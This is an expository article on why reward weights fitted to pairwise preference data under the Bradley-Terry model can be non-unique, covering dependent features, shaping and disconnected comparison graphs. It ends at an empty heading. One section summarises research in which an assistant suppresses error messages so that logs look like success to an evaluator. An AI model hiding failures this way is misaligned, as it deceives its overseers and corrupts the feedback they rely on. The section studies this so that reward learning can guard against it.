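# Non-unique reward weights from preference data with dependent features or disconnected comparisons

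## What is estimated from pairwise comparisons, and what would make the estimate unique?

Reward learning from preferences estimates a numerical reward function from people's choices between pairs of items, such as two chatbot answers to the same question or two trajectories of a robot attempting a task. An annotator picks the better item in each pair, a statistical model turns many such picks into a score for any item, and a training algorithm then adjusts a system so that its outputs score highly. Developers of large language models use this procedure and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the usual reason for asking for comparisons, which is that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one.

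The reward function estimated from pairwise comparisons may not be the only one that fits them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that if two reward functions imply the same preferences, no amount of preference data can tell them apart. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the question is which weight vectors fit the choices equally well, and whether it matters which of them an algorithm returns.

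### The Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward

The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 to measure players' "playing strengths", and to the 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry that gave it its name. Each item $i$ has a reward $r_i$, and the probability that an annotator prefers $i$ to $j$ is

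$$P(i \succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The log-odds of choosing one item over another equal the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better item, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Because the model assigns each item a single score, it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Identifiability concerns what can be learned from the data if the model is assumed to be true.

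A feature map $\phi$ turns an item into a vector of numbers, and a linear reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, $r = w\cdot\phi$. The coefficients $w$ are the reward weights. In a language model, $\phi$ can be the network's internal representation of the prompt and response, and Liu and colleagues list its length as 4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. (Developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, so $\phi$ moves during training as well. The linear analysis then describes the last layer with the features held still.)

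Put the linear reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and the two feature vectors enter only through their difference. For comparison $k$, define the difference vector

$$x_k=\phi(\text{preferred item})-\phi(\text{rejected item}),$$

so that the model gives the observed choice probability $\sigma(x_k\cdot w)$. Stack these vectors as rows and the result is the difference matrix $X$, with one row per comparison and one column per feature. The original feature vectors play no further part in the fit.

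This is logistic regression on feature differences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) credits this form to Springall in 1973. The model has no intercept because two items with identical features must each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an intercept would break that. Since each row lists the preferred item first, every label is 1, so a regression package that includes an intercept by default can fit the data perfectly by sending the intercept to infinity.

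Suppose, for example, that the features of a response are its number of correct claims and its length in hundreds of words. Response A has features (3, 2), response B has (1, 1), and the annotator prefers A. The difference vector is (2, 1). With weights (0.8, −0.4), which reward correctness and penalise length, A scores 1.6 and B scores 0.4, so the model's probability for this choice is $\sigma(1.2)$, about 77%.

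### The likelihood and its shape

Maximum likelihood chooses the weights that make the observed choices most probable. For $n$ independent comparisons the log-likelihood is

$$L(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\sigma(x_k\cdot w).$$

Write $p_k=\sigma(x_k\cdot w)$ for the fitted probability of the choice the annotator actually made. The gradient, which gives the direction of steepest improvement, is

$$\nabla L(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k)\,x_k .$$

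Each comparison pulls the weights along its difference vector, and the pull is stronger when the model gave the observed choice a lower probability. In the example, A's win pulls with strength 0.23 along (2, 1). If the annotator had chosen B, the pull would have had strength 0.77 in the opposite direction. No comparison pulls in a direction outside the span of the difference vectors.

The second derivatives form the Hessian, which measures curvature:

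$$\nabla^2 L(w)=-\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k(1-p_k)\,x_kx_k^{\top}=-X^{\top}DX,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $p_k(1-p_k)$. To find the curvature along some direction $v$ in weight space, multiply by $v$ on both sides:

$$v^{\top}\nabla^2L(w)\,v=-\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_k(1-p_k)\,(x_k\cdot v)^2 .$$

Every term in the sum is zero or positive, so the log-likelihood is concave and any local maximum is also a global maximum. At any finite $w$, each $p_k$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the curvature along $v$ is zero only if $x_k\cdot v=0$ for every comparison, that is, if $Xv=0$. A nonzero $v$ that satisfies this condition is an unidentified direction. Adding any multiple of it to the weights leaves every $x_k\cdot w$ unchanged, so the likelihood is constant along that direction.

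With only the comparison above, (1, −2) is such a direction. Adding it to (0.8, −0.4) gives weights of (1.8, −2.4), which penalise length six times as heavily but leave the fitted probability at 77%.

### The comparison graph and separate scores

Some applications have no features. A chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, needs only one score per model. The linear form covers this case with one-hot features, where $\phi(i)$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so $w_i$ is the reward of item $i$. Each difference vector then has a +1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and zeros elsewhere. At a maximum, the gradient is zero, so each item's actual number of wins equals its expected number under the fitted model.

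With one-hot features, the only thing that matters about the choice of questions is which items were compared with each other. The comparison graph records this. Its nodes are the items, and an edge joins two items if annotators compared them at least once. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) also weights each edge by the number of responses collected on that pair. The edges are undirected, so the graph does not record which item won.

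Arena data and reward-model data produce very different comparison graphs. The arena data that Sun and colleagues describe had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model played over 26,000 matches on average. In typical reward-model data, each response appears in just one comparison, so $N$ responses give $N/2$ comparisons and the graph consists of isolated edges. Separate scores for each response cannot be usefully estimated from such a graph, and they could not be used to score a new response anyway. Reward models therefore rely on features that many responses share.

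### Identifiability, uniqueness and existence

Three questions about the weights sound alike, and people often run them together.

The weights are *identifiable* if the true choice probabilities of the compared pairs, which we would know if annotators answered every question infinitely often, determine them uniquely. Since $\sigma$ is one-to-one, these probabilities give the exact reward difference for each compared pair and nothing more. Those differences determine a single $w$ only if the difference vectors span the whole feature space. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls this "the usual full-rank condition".

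*Uniqueness* means that the likelihood of the observed, finite data has at most one maximiser. Suppose two different weight vectors both maximise the likelihood. By concavity, the point halfway between them does at least as well, and it would do strictly better unless the two vectors gave the same reward difference on every comparison. So all maximisers give the same reward differences on the compared pairs, and they can differ only along an unidentified direction. If no such direction exists, there is at most one maximiser.

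*Existence* means that the likelihood has a finite maximiser. There is none under separation, when some direction in weight space gives the chosen option at least as high a score as the rejected one in every comparison, and a higher score in at least one. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weights grow in that direction.

Ten comparisons of the same two items, A and B, are enough to distinguish these. In the first column below, the model has one weight, and A and B differ by 1 in its single feature. In the second, each item has its own free score.

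| Result | One weight | Two separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| A wins 7 of 10 | One maximiser, $w=\log(7/3)\approx 0.85$ | Infinitely many maximisers, all with $r_A-r_B\approx 0.85$ |
| A wins 10 of 10 | No finite maximiser, though the weight is identifiable | No finite maximiser, and the scores are not identifiable |

Moving across a row changes identifiability. Moving down a column changes existence. Neither settles the other.

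For a given list of comparisons and a given feature map, identifiability and uniqueness do not depend on the answers. Reversing the answer to comparison $k$ replaces $x_k$ with $-x_k$, so the corresponding row of $X$ changes sign but spans the same line. A researcher can therefore check both properties before collecting any labels. (If no maximiser exists, "at most one" holds trivially.) Whether a maximiser exists does depend on the answers. Fang and colleagues call existence a probabilistic event, and their example is an item that defeats every opponent it meets, so its estimated score diverges to infinity. Li and Xu make the same distinction for general features by noting that a positive definite Fisher information matrix, the usual check that a design is informative in every direction, does not rule out separation in the observed answers.

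Identifiability and uniqueness share a condition when the list of pairs is fixed, but they can differ when a developer draws pairs at random from a larger pool. With 1,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, the matrix $X$ has 1,000 rows, so its rank is at most 1,000, and the weights can change along at least 3,096 independent directions without changing the fit. The maximiser, if there is one, is therefore not unique. Yet the pool as a whole may well identify every weight. In that case more draws would fix the problem, but they will not help if the pool itself has an unidentified direction.

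This confusion persists in current papers. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models using information about preference strength, describes the Bradley-Terry estimate as identifiable up to a constant when the comparison graph is *strongly* connected. Strong connection depends on who won. However the items are split into two groups, each group must contain an item that beat an item in the other. Ford proved in 1957 that this is the condition for a finite, unique estimate to exist. Identifiability up to a constant requires only a chain of comparisons between any two items, whoever won them. In the ten-to-nil case above, the graph is connected but not strongly connected, and the true choice probability would still determine the reward difference. The statement in *ResponseRank* is defensible if "identifiable" means "exists and is unique". But a reader who takes it literally would blame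 the choice of comparisons when the problem is in their outcomes, and the two problems have different remedies.

### The constant and the noise scale

Two ambiguities come with the Bradley-Terry model whatever the comparisons are.

The first ambiguity is an additive constant. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every difference unchanged, so choices can't determine the overall level of reward. When each item has its own score, statisticians fix the level by requiring the scores to sum to zero or by setting one chosen item's score to zero. With a linear reward, the constant affects the weights only if some weight vector gives all items the same nonzero reward. The simplest case, which Liu and colleagues point out, is a feature map with a constant component. That component cancels in every difference vector, so its weight could be anything and the component can be dropped. If no weight vector gives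 all items the same nonzero reward, the weights don't have this ambiguity, but the level of the reward still comes from the feature map rather than from people's preferences. The feature map assigns a reward of 0 to any item whose features are all zero.

The second ambiguity concerns noise. One way to derive the model is to suppose that an annotator perceives each reward with a random error and picks whichever item seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale $s$, the choice probability is

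$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\phi(i)-w\cdot\phi(j)}{s}\right).$$

As $s$ shrinks towards zero, the annotator always picks the better item, and as it grows, the choices approach coin flips. Multiplying both $w$ and $s$ by the same positive number changes nothing observable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling the noise, which has the same effect as halving every reward difference, lowers the rate at which annotators label a pair correctly from 90% to 75%. We cannot tell from the 75% alone whether the items are close in reward or the annotators are careless.

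The usual remedy is to set $s=1$, which measures reward in units of annotator noise. Other papers keep the ratio explicit. For example, *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers a user's reward weights to merge several expert models, reports uncertainty intervals for the weights divided by the noise temperature. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, the likelihood also identifies only a ratio and not its separate parts. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), DPO's parameter β is the weight on staying close to a reference policy divided by the annotator-noise scale.

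Giving each annotator a separate noise level does not remove the problem. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates each crowdworker's reliability together with the rewards, and it still has to fix the overall scale. Reliability ranges from 1 for a worker who follows the model, through 0 for one who guesses, to −1 for one who answers perversely. Differences in what annotators value and attention limits that the model leaves out cause other kinds of non-identifiability, which are a separate subject. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that passive comparisons alone cannot separate such limits from reward.

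Once $s$ is fixed at 1, the length of the weight vector, unlike the constant, is no longer arbitrary. Doubling $w$ doubles every fitted log-odds, which changes the likelihood unless all the fitted differences are zero. The only remaining freedom in the weights is along directions $v$ with $Xv=0$.

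## Why do linearly dependent features leave the weights undetermined?

Suppose two features of an answer always rise and fall together within a pair. We can then learn their combined worth from the annotators' choices, but not how much each feature contributes. More generally, the problem arises whenever a change $v$ to the weights has effects that cancel in every comparison, which is the condition $Xv=0$.

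### The rank condition

The formula for the Hessian implies that the likelihood is constant along a nonzero vector $v$ exactly when $Xv=0$, whatever the starting weights and whether or not a maximiser exists. The true choice probabilities determine only the values of $x_k\cdot w$, so the weights are identifiable exactly when no such $v$ exists, which means that $X$ has full column rank $d$, the number of features. Otherwise, the weights are unidentified along $d-\operatorname{rank}X$ independent directions.

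A convenient way to check the rank is through the second-moment matrix of the differences,

$$M=\frac1n X^{\top}X=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_kx_k^{\top},\qquad v^{\top}Mv=\frac1n\lVert Xv\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand identity shows that $M$ is positive definite exactly when $X$ has full column rank. $M$ is $d \times d$ regardless of the number of comparisons, and its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are the unidentified directions. The Fisher information matrix has the same null space because it only multiplies each comparison's contribution by $p_k(1-p_k)$. Li and Xu bound these factors between $1/(4B)$ and $1/4$ when no compared pair has true odds more lopsided than $B$ to 1.

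$M$ is computed without subtracting a mean, so its common name, the feature covariance, is misleading. Suppose the model has one feature, the number of correct claims, and one answer in every pair has exactly one more correct claim than the other. If the data always list that answer first, the feature difference is 1 in every row and its variance is zero. The weight is still identifiable, because it equals the log-odds that annotators prefer the more correct answer. $M$ equals 1 here, and this nonzero value correctly indicates that the weight is identifiable. Listing some pairs in the opposite order would change the centred covariance but not $M$.

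### What all the maximisers have in common

Since maximisers can differ only along unidentified directions, one finite maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat w$ is enough to find all the others. The full set of estimates is

$$\{\hat w+v : Xv=0\}.$$

The estimates form a point, a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set, with dimension $d-\operatorname{rank}X$. For each compared pair, all of them give the same fitted probability.

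Two training runs can thus return very different weights that fit the data equally well. Held-out accuracy won't distinguish them either if the held-out pairs have the same dependence among their features. A developer who reads the weights as a description of what annotators value needs to know which statements about the weights hold for every estimate that fits equally well.

Take a new pair with difference vector $c$, so that the model's log-odds for it are $c\cdot w$. The row space of $X$ consists of all the vectors we can make by adding up multiples of its rows. If $c$ lies in it, then $c=X^{\top}a$ for some coefficients $a$, and

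$$c\cdot w=a\cdot(Xw).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the fitted differences, which all the estimates share, so $c\cdot w$ is a determined contrast. For instance, suppose the fitted odds are 3 to 1 for a pair with difference (2, 1) and 2 to 1 for a pair with difference (0, 1). Adding the two rows gives (2, 2), so every estimate predicts odds of 6 to 1 for a pair that differs by (2, 2), even if nobody ever compared such a pair. (This relies on the linear model being right. The row space only guarantees that the estimates give the same answer.)

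Now suppose $c$ lies outside the row space. Split it into $c=c_{\text{row}}+u$, where $c_{\text{row}}$ is in the row space and $u$ is perpendicular to it. Then $u$ is nonzero and $Xu=0$, so $\hat w+tu$ is an estimate for every $t$, and

$$c\cdot(\hat w+tu)=c\cdot\hat w+t\lVert u\rVert^2 .$$

As $t$ varies, this takes every real value. The likelihood therefore either determines the predicted probability for a new pair exactly or allows every value strictly between 0 and 1.

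The true weights split in the same way. Li and Xu show that, when the rank condition fails, projecting the true weights onto the informative directions does not change the choice probabilities for any queried pair. Even unlimited answers about those pairs could therefore recover only the projection.

### Two features that always differ together

Return to answers described by their number of correct claims and their length in hundreds of words. Suppose that in every comparison one answer has one more correct claim and is also 100 words longer, so the difference is (1, 1). Annotators prefer the longer, more correct answer in 3 of 4 comparisons. With the preferred answer first,

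$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\\1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights enter the likelihood only through their sum $s=w_1+w_2$:

$$L(w)=3\log\sigma(s)+\log\sigma(-s).$$

Setting the derivative $3(1-\sigma(s))-\sigma(s)$ to zero gives $\sigma(s)=3/4$, so $s=\ln 3\approx1.10$. Every weight vector on the line $w_1+w_2=\ln3$ is a maximum-likelihood estimate, and the unidentified direction is (1, −1).

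Suppose we want to predict the choice between two answers whose feature difference is (1, −1), meaning the first has one more correct claim and is 100 words shorter. The log-odds of choosing the first are $w_1-w_2$, which the data don't constrain.

| Weights on (correct claims, length) | Pair with difference (1, 1) | Pair with difference (2, 2) | Pair with difference (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.10, −2.00) | 75% | 90% | 99.4% |
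| (1.10, 0) | 75% | 90% | 75% |
| (0.55, 0.55) | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| (0, 1.10) | 75% | 90% | 25% |
| (−2.00, 3.10) | 75% | 90% | 0.6% |

The estimate in the top row describes annotators who care about correctness and dislike padding, while the one in the bottom row describes annotators who like long answers and dislike correct ones. More data of this kind would not distinguish the two. With 300 wins in 400 comparisons, the usual standard error of $w_1+w_2$ falls from about 1.15 to 0.12, but the uncertainty about $w_1-w_2$ stays infinite.

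A new pair's preference probability can be undetermined even if its feature difference is close in direction to those of the compared pairs. A difference of (2, 1) points mostly in the direction of (1, 1), but its log-odds are $2w_1+w_2=\ln3+w_1$, and $w_1$ is free. Across the estimates in the table, this probability ranges from 29% to more than 98%, and other points on the line give values outside that range. A constraint or a penalty would select one point on the line, but that choice would not be based on the annotators' answers.

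### Where the dependence comes from

Exact dependence usually has an ordinary cause. In the small matrices below, each row is a distinct question, with the items in arbitrary order. Repeating a question or reversing its answer wouldn't change the unidentified directions. We assume that annotators answered each question several times and disagreed enough for a finite estimate to exist.

The simplest cause is a duplicated feature, perhaps in different units. If a robot's reward includes the duration of a trajectory in minutes and again in seconds, then

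$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&60\\2&120\\-3&-180\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}60\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The data determine the total value of a minute, $w_1+60w_2$, and neither weight alone. (A word count and a token count would be close to duplicates without matching exactly. The weights would then be identifiable in principle but very poorly estimated.)

Category indicators cause the same trouble. Give each answer three features that record whether it is in English, French or German, with a 1 for its language and zeros elsewhere. Comparing English with French and French with German gives

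$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The three indicators sum to one for every answer, so the differences between two answers' indicators sum to zero. This is the "dummy variable trap" from regression, which normally requires an intercept. The Bradley-Terry model has no intercept, but subtracting one item from the other removes any constant, which has the same effect. If the model also has a set of indicators for format, it gains a second unidentified direction. Within each set, only the differences between the categories' weights have meaning, so a negative weight on French doesn't show that annotators dislike French.

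A less obvious version arises when each item has its own score in addition to shared features. Li and Xu discuss this model with four items whose single shared feature takes the values 0, 7, 2 and 1. Comparing neighbouring items in the list gives

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0&-7\\0&1&-1&0&5\\0&0&1&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where the last column belongs to the shared feature. One unidentified direction, (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), is the familiar constant. The other is (0, 7, 2, 1, −1), which takes one unit of weight away from the shared feature and hands its effect back to the items one by one. The separate scores can imitate any effect of the feature, so the model needs a constraint that divides the credit between them.

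A feature that is equal in both items of every pair gives a column of zeros. Properties of the prompt are the usual example. Liu and colleagues illustrate preference data with a question about who is the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and the annotator preferred another model's longer answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that such facts can change. Both answers belong to the same question, so an indicator for political questions cancels. With features for correct claims and for political questions,

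$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The missing weight doesn't affect the ranking of answers to a single prompt, because its term cancels there too. To learn whether correctness matters more for political questions, the developer needs a feature that multiplies the number of correct claims by the political indicator. An extra correct claim then gives a difference of (1, 1) on a political question and (1, 0) on any other, and these two rows are linearly independent.

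The column is also zero if a feature never varies in the data at all. Suppose that the features are correct claims, the presence of computer code, and length, and that no answer in the dataset contains code:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\2&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The algebra is the same as for the prompt property, but this undetermined weight may well matter later. Once the system can choose between an answer with code and one without, the reward depends on a weight that no annotator has influenced.

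Finally, there may be more features than independent comparisons. Two questions about three features might give

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\1\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

No column here is zero and no two columns are proportional, so a check for duplicated features would miss the dependence. The comparison about the South African president is an extreme case. The preferred answer was more correct, longer and more cautious than the other answer, and we can't tell from one comparison how much each difference contributed to the preference.

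"Independent" is the important word when counting comparisons. If annotators compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, the third difference vector is the sum of the first two and adds nothing to the rank. Comparing $m$ answers to a prompt in every possible pair gives $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons but adds at most $m-1$ to the rank. With four answers per prompt, that is six comparisons and a rank of at most three. A linear reward on the 768 features that Liu and colleagues list for the smallest GPT-2 would need at least 256 such prompts, and the 12,288 features of the largest GPT-3 would need at least 4,096. These are minimums, since any of the other causes of dependence raises them. (If all the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, which means that nobody repeated a question or closed a loop, some weight vector fits every answer perfectly. The data are then separated, and no finite estimate exists.)

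### Why a covariance check on the items is not enough

A careful developer might look for dependence by computing the covariance of the features across all the responses in the dataset. This check can pass when the weights are badly unidentified. Take two prompts with two responses each, described by two features:

| Prompt | One response | The other response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
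| B | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Across the four responses, each feature has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and their correlation is zero, so the covariance matrix has full rank. But annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, and within each prompt the two features change in proportion to each other. The differences therefore have rank one, and the estimation problem is the same as in the example with correct claims and length.

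The two checks can disagree because they put different conditions on the score $v\cdot\phi(i)$ that a direction $v$ gives to each item. The covariance across items has a zero direction $v$ only if this score is the same for all items. For the difference matrix, $Xv=0$ if the two items in every compared pair have the same score, so the score is constant within each connected component of the comparison graph but may differ between components. In the table, $v=(1,-1)$ scores both responses to prompt A at −1 and both responses to prompt B at 1.

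So if the comparison graph is connected, a full-rank covariance across items does guarantee identifiable weights. If the graph has several components, it doesn't. Reward-model data fall into the latter group whenever annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, because every prompt then has at least one component of its own. Li and Xu make the role of the graph explicit by factoring the second-moment matrix. Without constraints on the weights, it is

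$$M=F^{\top}\mathcal{L}F,$$

where $F$ has one row of features per item and $\mathcal{L}$ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix that records which items annotators compared and how often. The same features can give a full-rank $M$ with one set of questions and a deficient $M$ with another. It is simplest to compute $M$ from the differences themselves.

### Potential-based shaping

Some dependence is built into sequential tasks. In these tasks, a reward function assigns a number to each transition $(s,a,s')$, a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a reward $t$ steps into the future multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ of at most 1. Lang and Forré (2025) show in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that this return is a linear reward $w\cdot\phi$. The feature vector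 $\phi$ has one entry per transition, equal to the discounted number of times the trajectory makes that transition, and the weights $w$ are the rewards of the individual transitions.

Now choose any function $h$ on the states, called a potential, and add $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ to the reward of every transition. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this operation, potential shaping, never changes which policies are optimal. Over $n$ steps the added terms amount to

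$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma h(s_{t+1})-h(s_t)\big)=\gamma^n h(s_n)-h(s_0).$$

Each intermediate state appears twice with opposite signs, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. Let $v$ be the vector with entries $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$. If two trajectories have the same length, first state and last state, their difference vector $x$ satisfies $x\cdot v=0$. If every comparison is between two such trajectories, every potential whose shaping terms are not all zero gives an unidentified direction. For infinite trajectories with $\gamma<1$, the term for the last state goes to zero, so the trajectories only need to share a first state.

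Suppose annotators compare every possible pair of complete, infinite trajectories that begin in an initial state, and we know all the choice probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward function is then determined up to two kinds of change, which together span the null space. The first is shaping by a potential that takes the same value at all initial states. The second is any change to the rewards of transitions that the system can never reach, which corresponds to a feature that never varies.

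Comparing fragments of trajectories changes this, because fragments can have different endpoints. Imagine a robot that must reach a desk 3 metres away, with no discounting. Its features are the number of collisions and its progress, meaning the total reduction in its distance from the desk. A direct route passes through distances 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a detour passes through 3, 4, 2 and 0. Both make 3 metres of progress in total, as must every route from this starting point that arrives, so complete routes carry no information about the weight on progress. If annotators instead see only the first step of each route, progress is 1 metre on the direct route and −1 on the detour. Suppose the direct route has one collision, after its first step, and the detour has none. The matrices are then

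$$X_{\text{routes}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X_{\text{routes and clips}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the limiting case, Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of every length, including zero. A zero-length fragment is a single state with a return of 0. With the noise scale set to 1, the log-odds of preferring a single transition to a zero-length fragment equal that transition's reward. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, without leaving an additive constant undetermined.

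That result depends on asking annotators a strange question, whether one step is better than nothing happening at all. If they only compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every transition raises both returns equally, so the constant is unidentified. The model also assumes that annotators judge a clip by the reward inside it. An annotator who favours the clip that ends closer to the desk, because the robot is about to succeed, is adding a potential of their own, which the fit would attribute to the reward for progress. Clips therefore make the shaping terms identifiable only if annotators behave as the model assumes.

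### Features the evaluator cannot observe

Dependence can also arise because the person giving feedback doesn't see everything that happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an evaluator who sees only an observation $o$ of each trajectory, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about which trajectories might have produced it and prefers the observation with the higher expected return under that belief. If $G$ is the vector of true returns and the matrix $\mathbf B$ has a row of belief probabilities for each observation, the choice probability is

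$$P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big((\mathbf BG)(o)-(\mathbf BG)(o')\big).$$

The feedback depends on $G$ only through $\mathbf BG$, so a change $G'$ with $\mathbf BG'=0$ has no effect on it. Not every such change is admissible, however, since the returns must come from some reward function. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a reward function into returns. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback determines the returns up to an additive constant exactly when

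$$\ker\mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}.$$

Every nonzero change in returns that some reward function could produce has a nonzero expected value under the evaluator's beliefs for at least one observation.

One of their examples violates the condition. A software assistant installs a package and can suppress error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed messages. Suppose an evaluator who sees this log assigns probability 3/4 to an ordinary success and 1/4 to a success with messages suppressed. The believed features of the log are then (3/4, 1/4), and (−1, 3) is an unidentified direction. Raising the reward for suppressing messages by 30 and lowering the reward for an ordinary success by 10 would leave the evaluator's choices unchanged. The two features vary in the world, but the evaluator always believes they occur in the same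 proportion, so they act much like two features that always differ together.

In their other example, the assistant can install a package silently, install it with a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, or skip it. An empty log again could mean either that the installation succeeded or that the assistant didn't attempt it. But no assignment of rewards to individual states can produce the only change in returns that the evaluator's beliefs would hide, so the intersection contains only zero and the feedback determines the returns. Partial observation therefore doesn't always make the returns unidentifiable. Finding out whether it does requires checking the intersection, because counting the things the evaluator can't see isn't enough.

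All of this assumes that the learning algorithm is given the evaluator's beliefs. Standard RLHF instead assumes the evaluator sees everything, which adds a modelling error to any ambiguity. Lang and colleagues separated the two problems by simulating evaluators in four versions of these tasks. The standard method missed the optimal policy in all four, while a method given the correct beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in the one failure, the error-suppression task, and in one of the three successes, which they attributed to luck. Four toy settings are more a check on the theory than evidence about real systems, but they show that a correct model of the evaluator can't supply information that the feedback lacks.

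Beliefs about entire trajectories are unrealistic for complex tasks, so Lang and Forré restate the problem with features. The evaluator assigns believed feature values to each observation, and the kernel condition above becomes a special case. They show that the feedback determines all the returns if the true feature vector of every trajectory lies in the span of the believed feature vectors. This is the row-space condition again, with beliefs as the rows. (Their main result assumes that evaluators report scores. For comparisons, the rows are differences between believed feature vectors, and the differences between true feature vectors must lie in their span.)

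The beliefs don't have to be accurate. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it. Their approval still showed that they valued grasping, and an algorithm that knew of the mistake could credit the approval to grasping. But if an evaluator always assumes that the assistant suppressed nothing, their belief about that feature never varies. The feature's column is then zero, and its weight stays undetermined however many logs they compare.

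Shaping terms and hidden features both satisfy $Xv=0$, but Lang and colleagues point out that only hidden features can change how trajectories are ranked. Under the usual assumptions, potential shaping changes every complete trajectory's return by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. The direction for suppressed error messages raises the returns of some trajectories and lowers those of others, and the evaluator's feedback is equally compatible with a reward that favours hiding errors and one that punishes it.

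## What can be learned when the comparisons fall into separate groups?

The choice of which items to compare can leave rewards undetermined even without features. The simplest case is a leaderboard, where each item has its own free score and the vector of scores $r$ replaces the weights $w$. If the comparison graph has several connected components, we can add the same constant to every score in one component without changing the reward difference in any compared pair.

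### The graph Laplacian and its null space

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of comparisons between items $i$ and $j$. Multiplying out the one-hot form of $X$, in which each row has a +1 for the winner and a −1 for the loser, gives

$$(X^{\top}X)_{ii}=\sum_{j\neq i}n_{ij},\qquad (X^{\top}X)_{ij}=-n_{ij}\quad (i\neq j).$$

Each comparison adds 1 to the diagonal entries of its two items and subtracts 1 from the two off-diagonal entries that join them. The resulting matrix is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, with each edge weighted by its number of comparisons. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) divides this Laplacian by the total number of comparisons, which gives the second-moment matrix $M$.

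For any vector $v$ with one entry per item,

$$v^{\top}X^{\top}Xv=\lVert Xv\rVert^2=\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

The sum is zero only if $v_i=v_j$ for every pair that annotators compared. If they compared A with B and B with C, then $v_A=v_B=v_C$, and the same argument runs along any chain. So $v$ must be constant on each connected component, and nothing ties its value on one component to its value on another. Every such $v$ is a combination

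$$v=a_1\mathbf 1_{C_1}+\dots+a_K\mathbf 1_{C_K},$$

where $C_1,\dots,C_K$ are the components and $\mathbf 1_{C_k}$ is the indicator vector of $C_k$, with a 1 for each item in that component and a 0 for every other item. These $K$ indicator vectors are linearly independent, so the null space has dimension $K$, and $N$ items yield $N-K$ independent reward differences.

The Hessian of the log-likelihood has the same null space. When the graph is connected, $K=1$ and the null space contains only multiples of the all-ones vector. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) notes this in proving that the estimate is unique.

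The $K$ components therefore leave $K$ free constants. One combination of these constants shifts all the scores together, which leaves the differences between items unchanged. The other $K-1$ set the components' positions relative to one another, so they change the differences between items in different components. The usual conventions for fixing the level of the scores remove only the common shift.

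The null space also determines which contrasts can be learned from the data. The data determine a contrast $c\cdot r$ exactly when the entries of $c$ sum to zero within every component. They therefore determine the difference in reward between two items in the same component, but not between items in separate components.

### Four items in two groups

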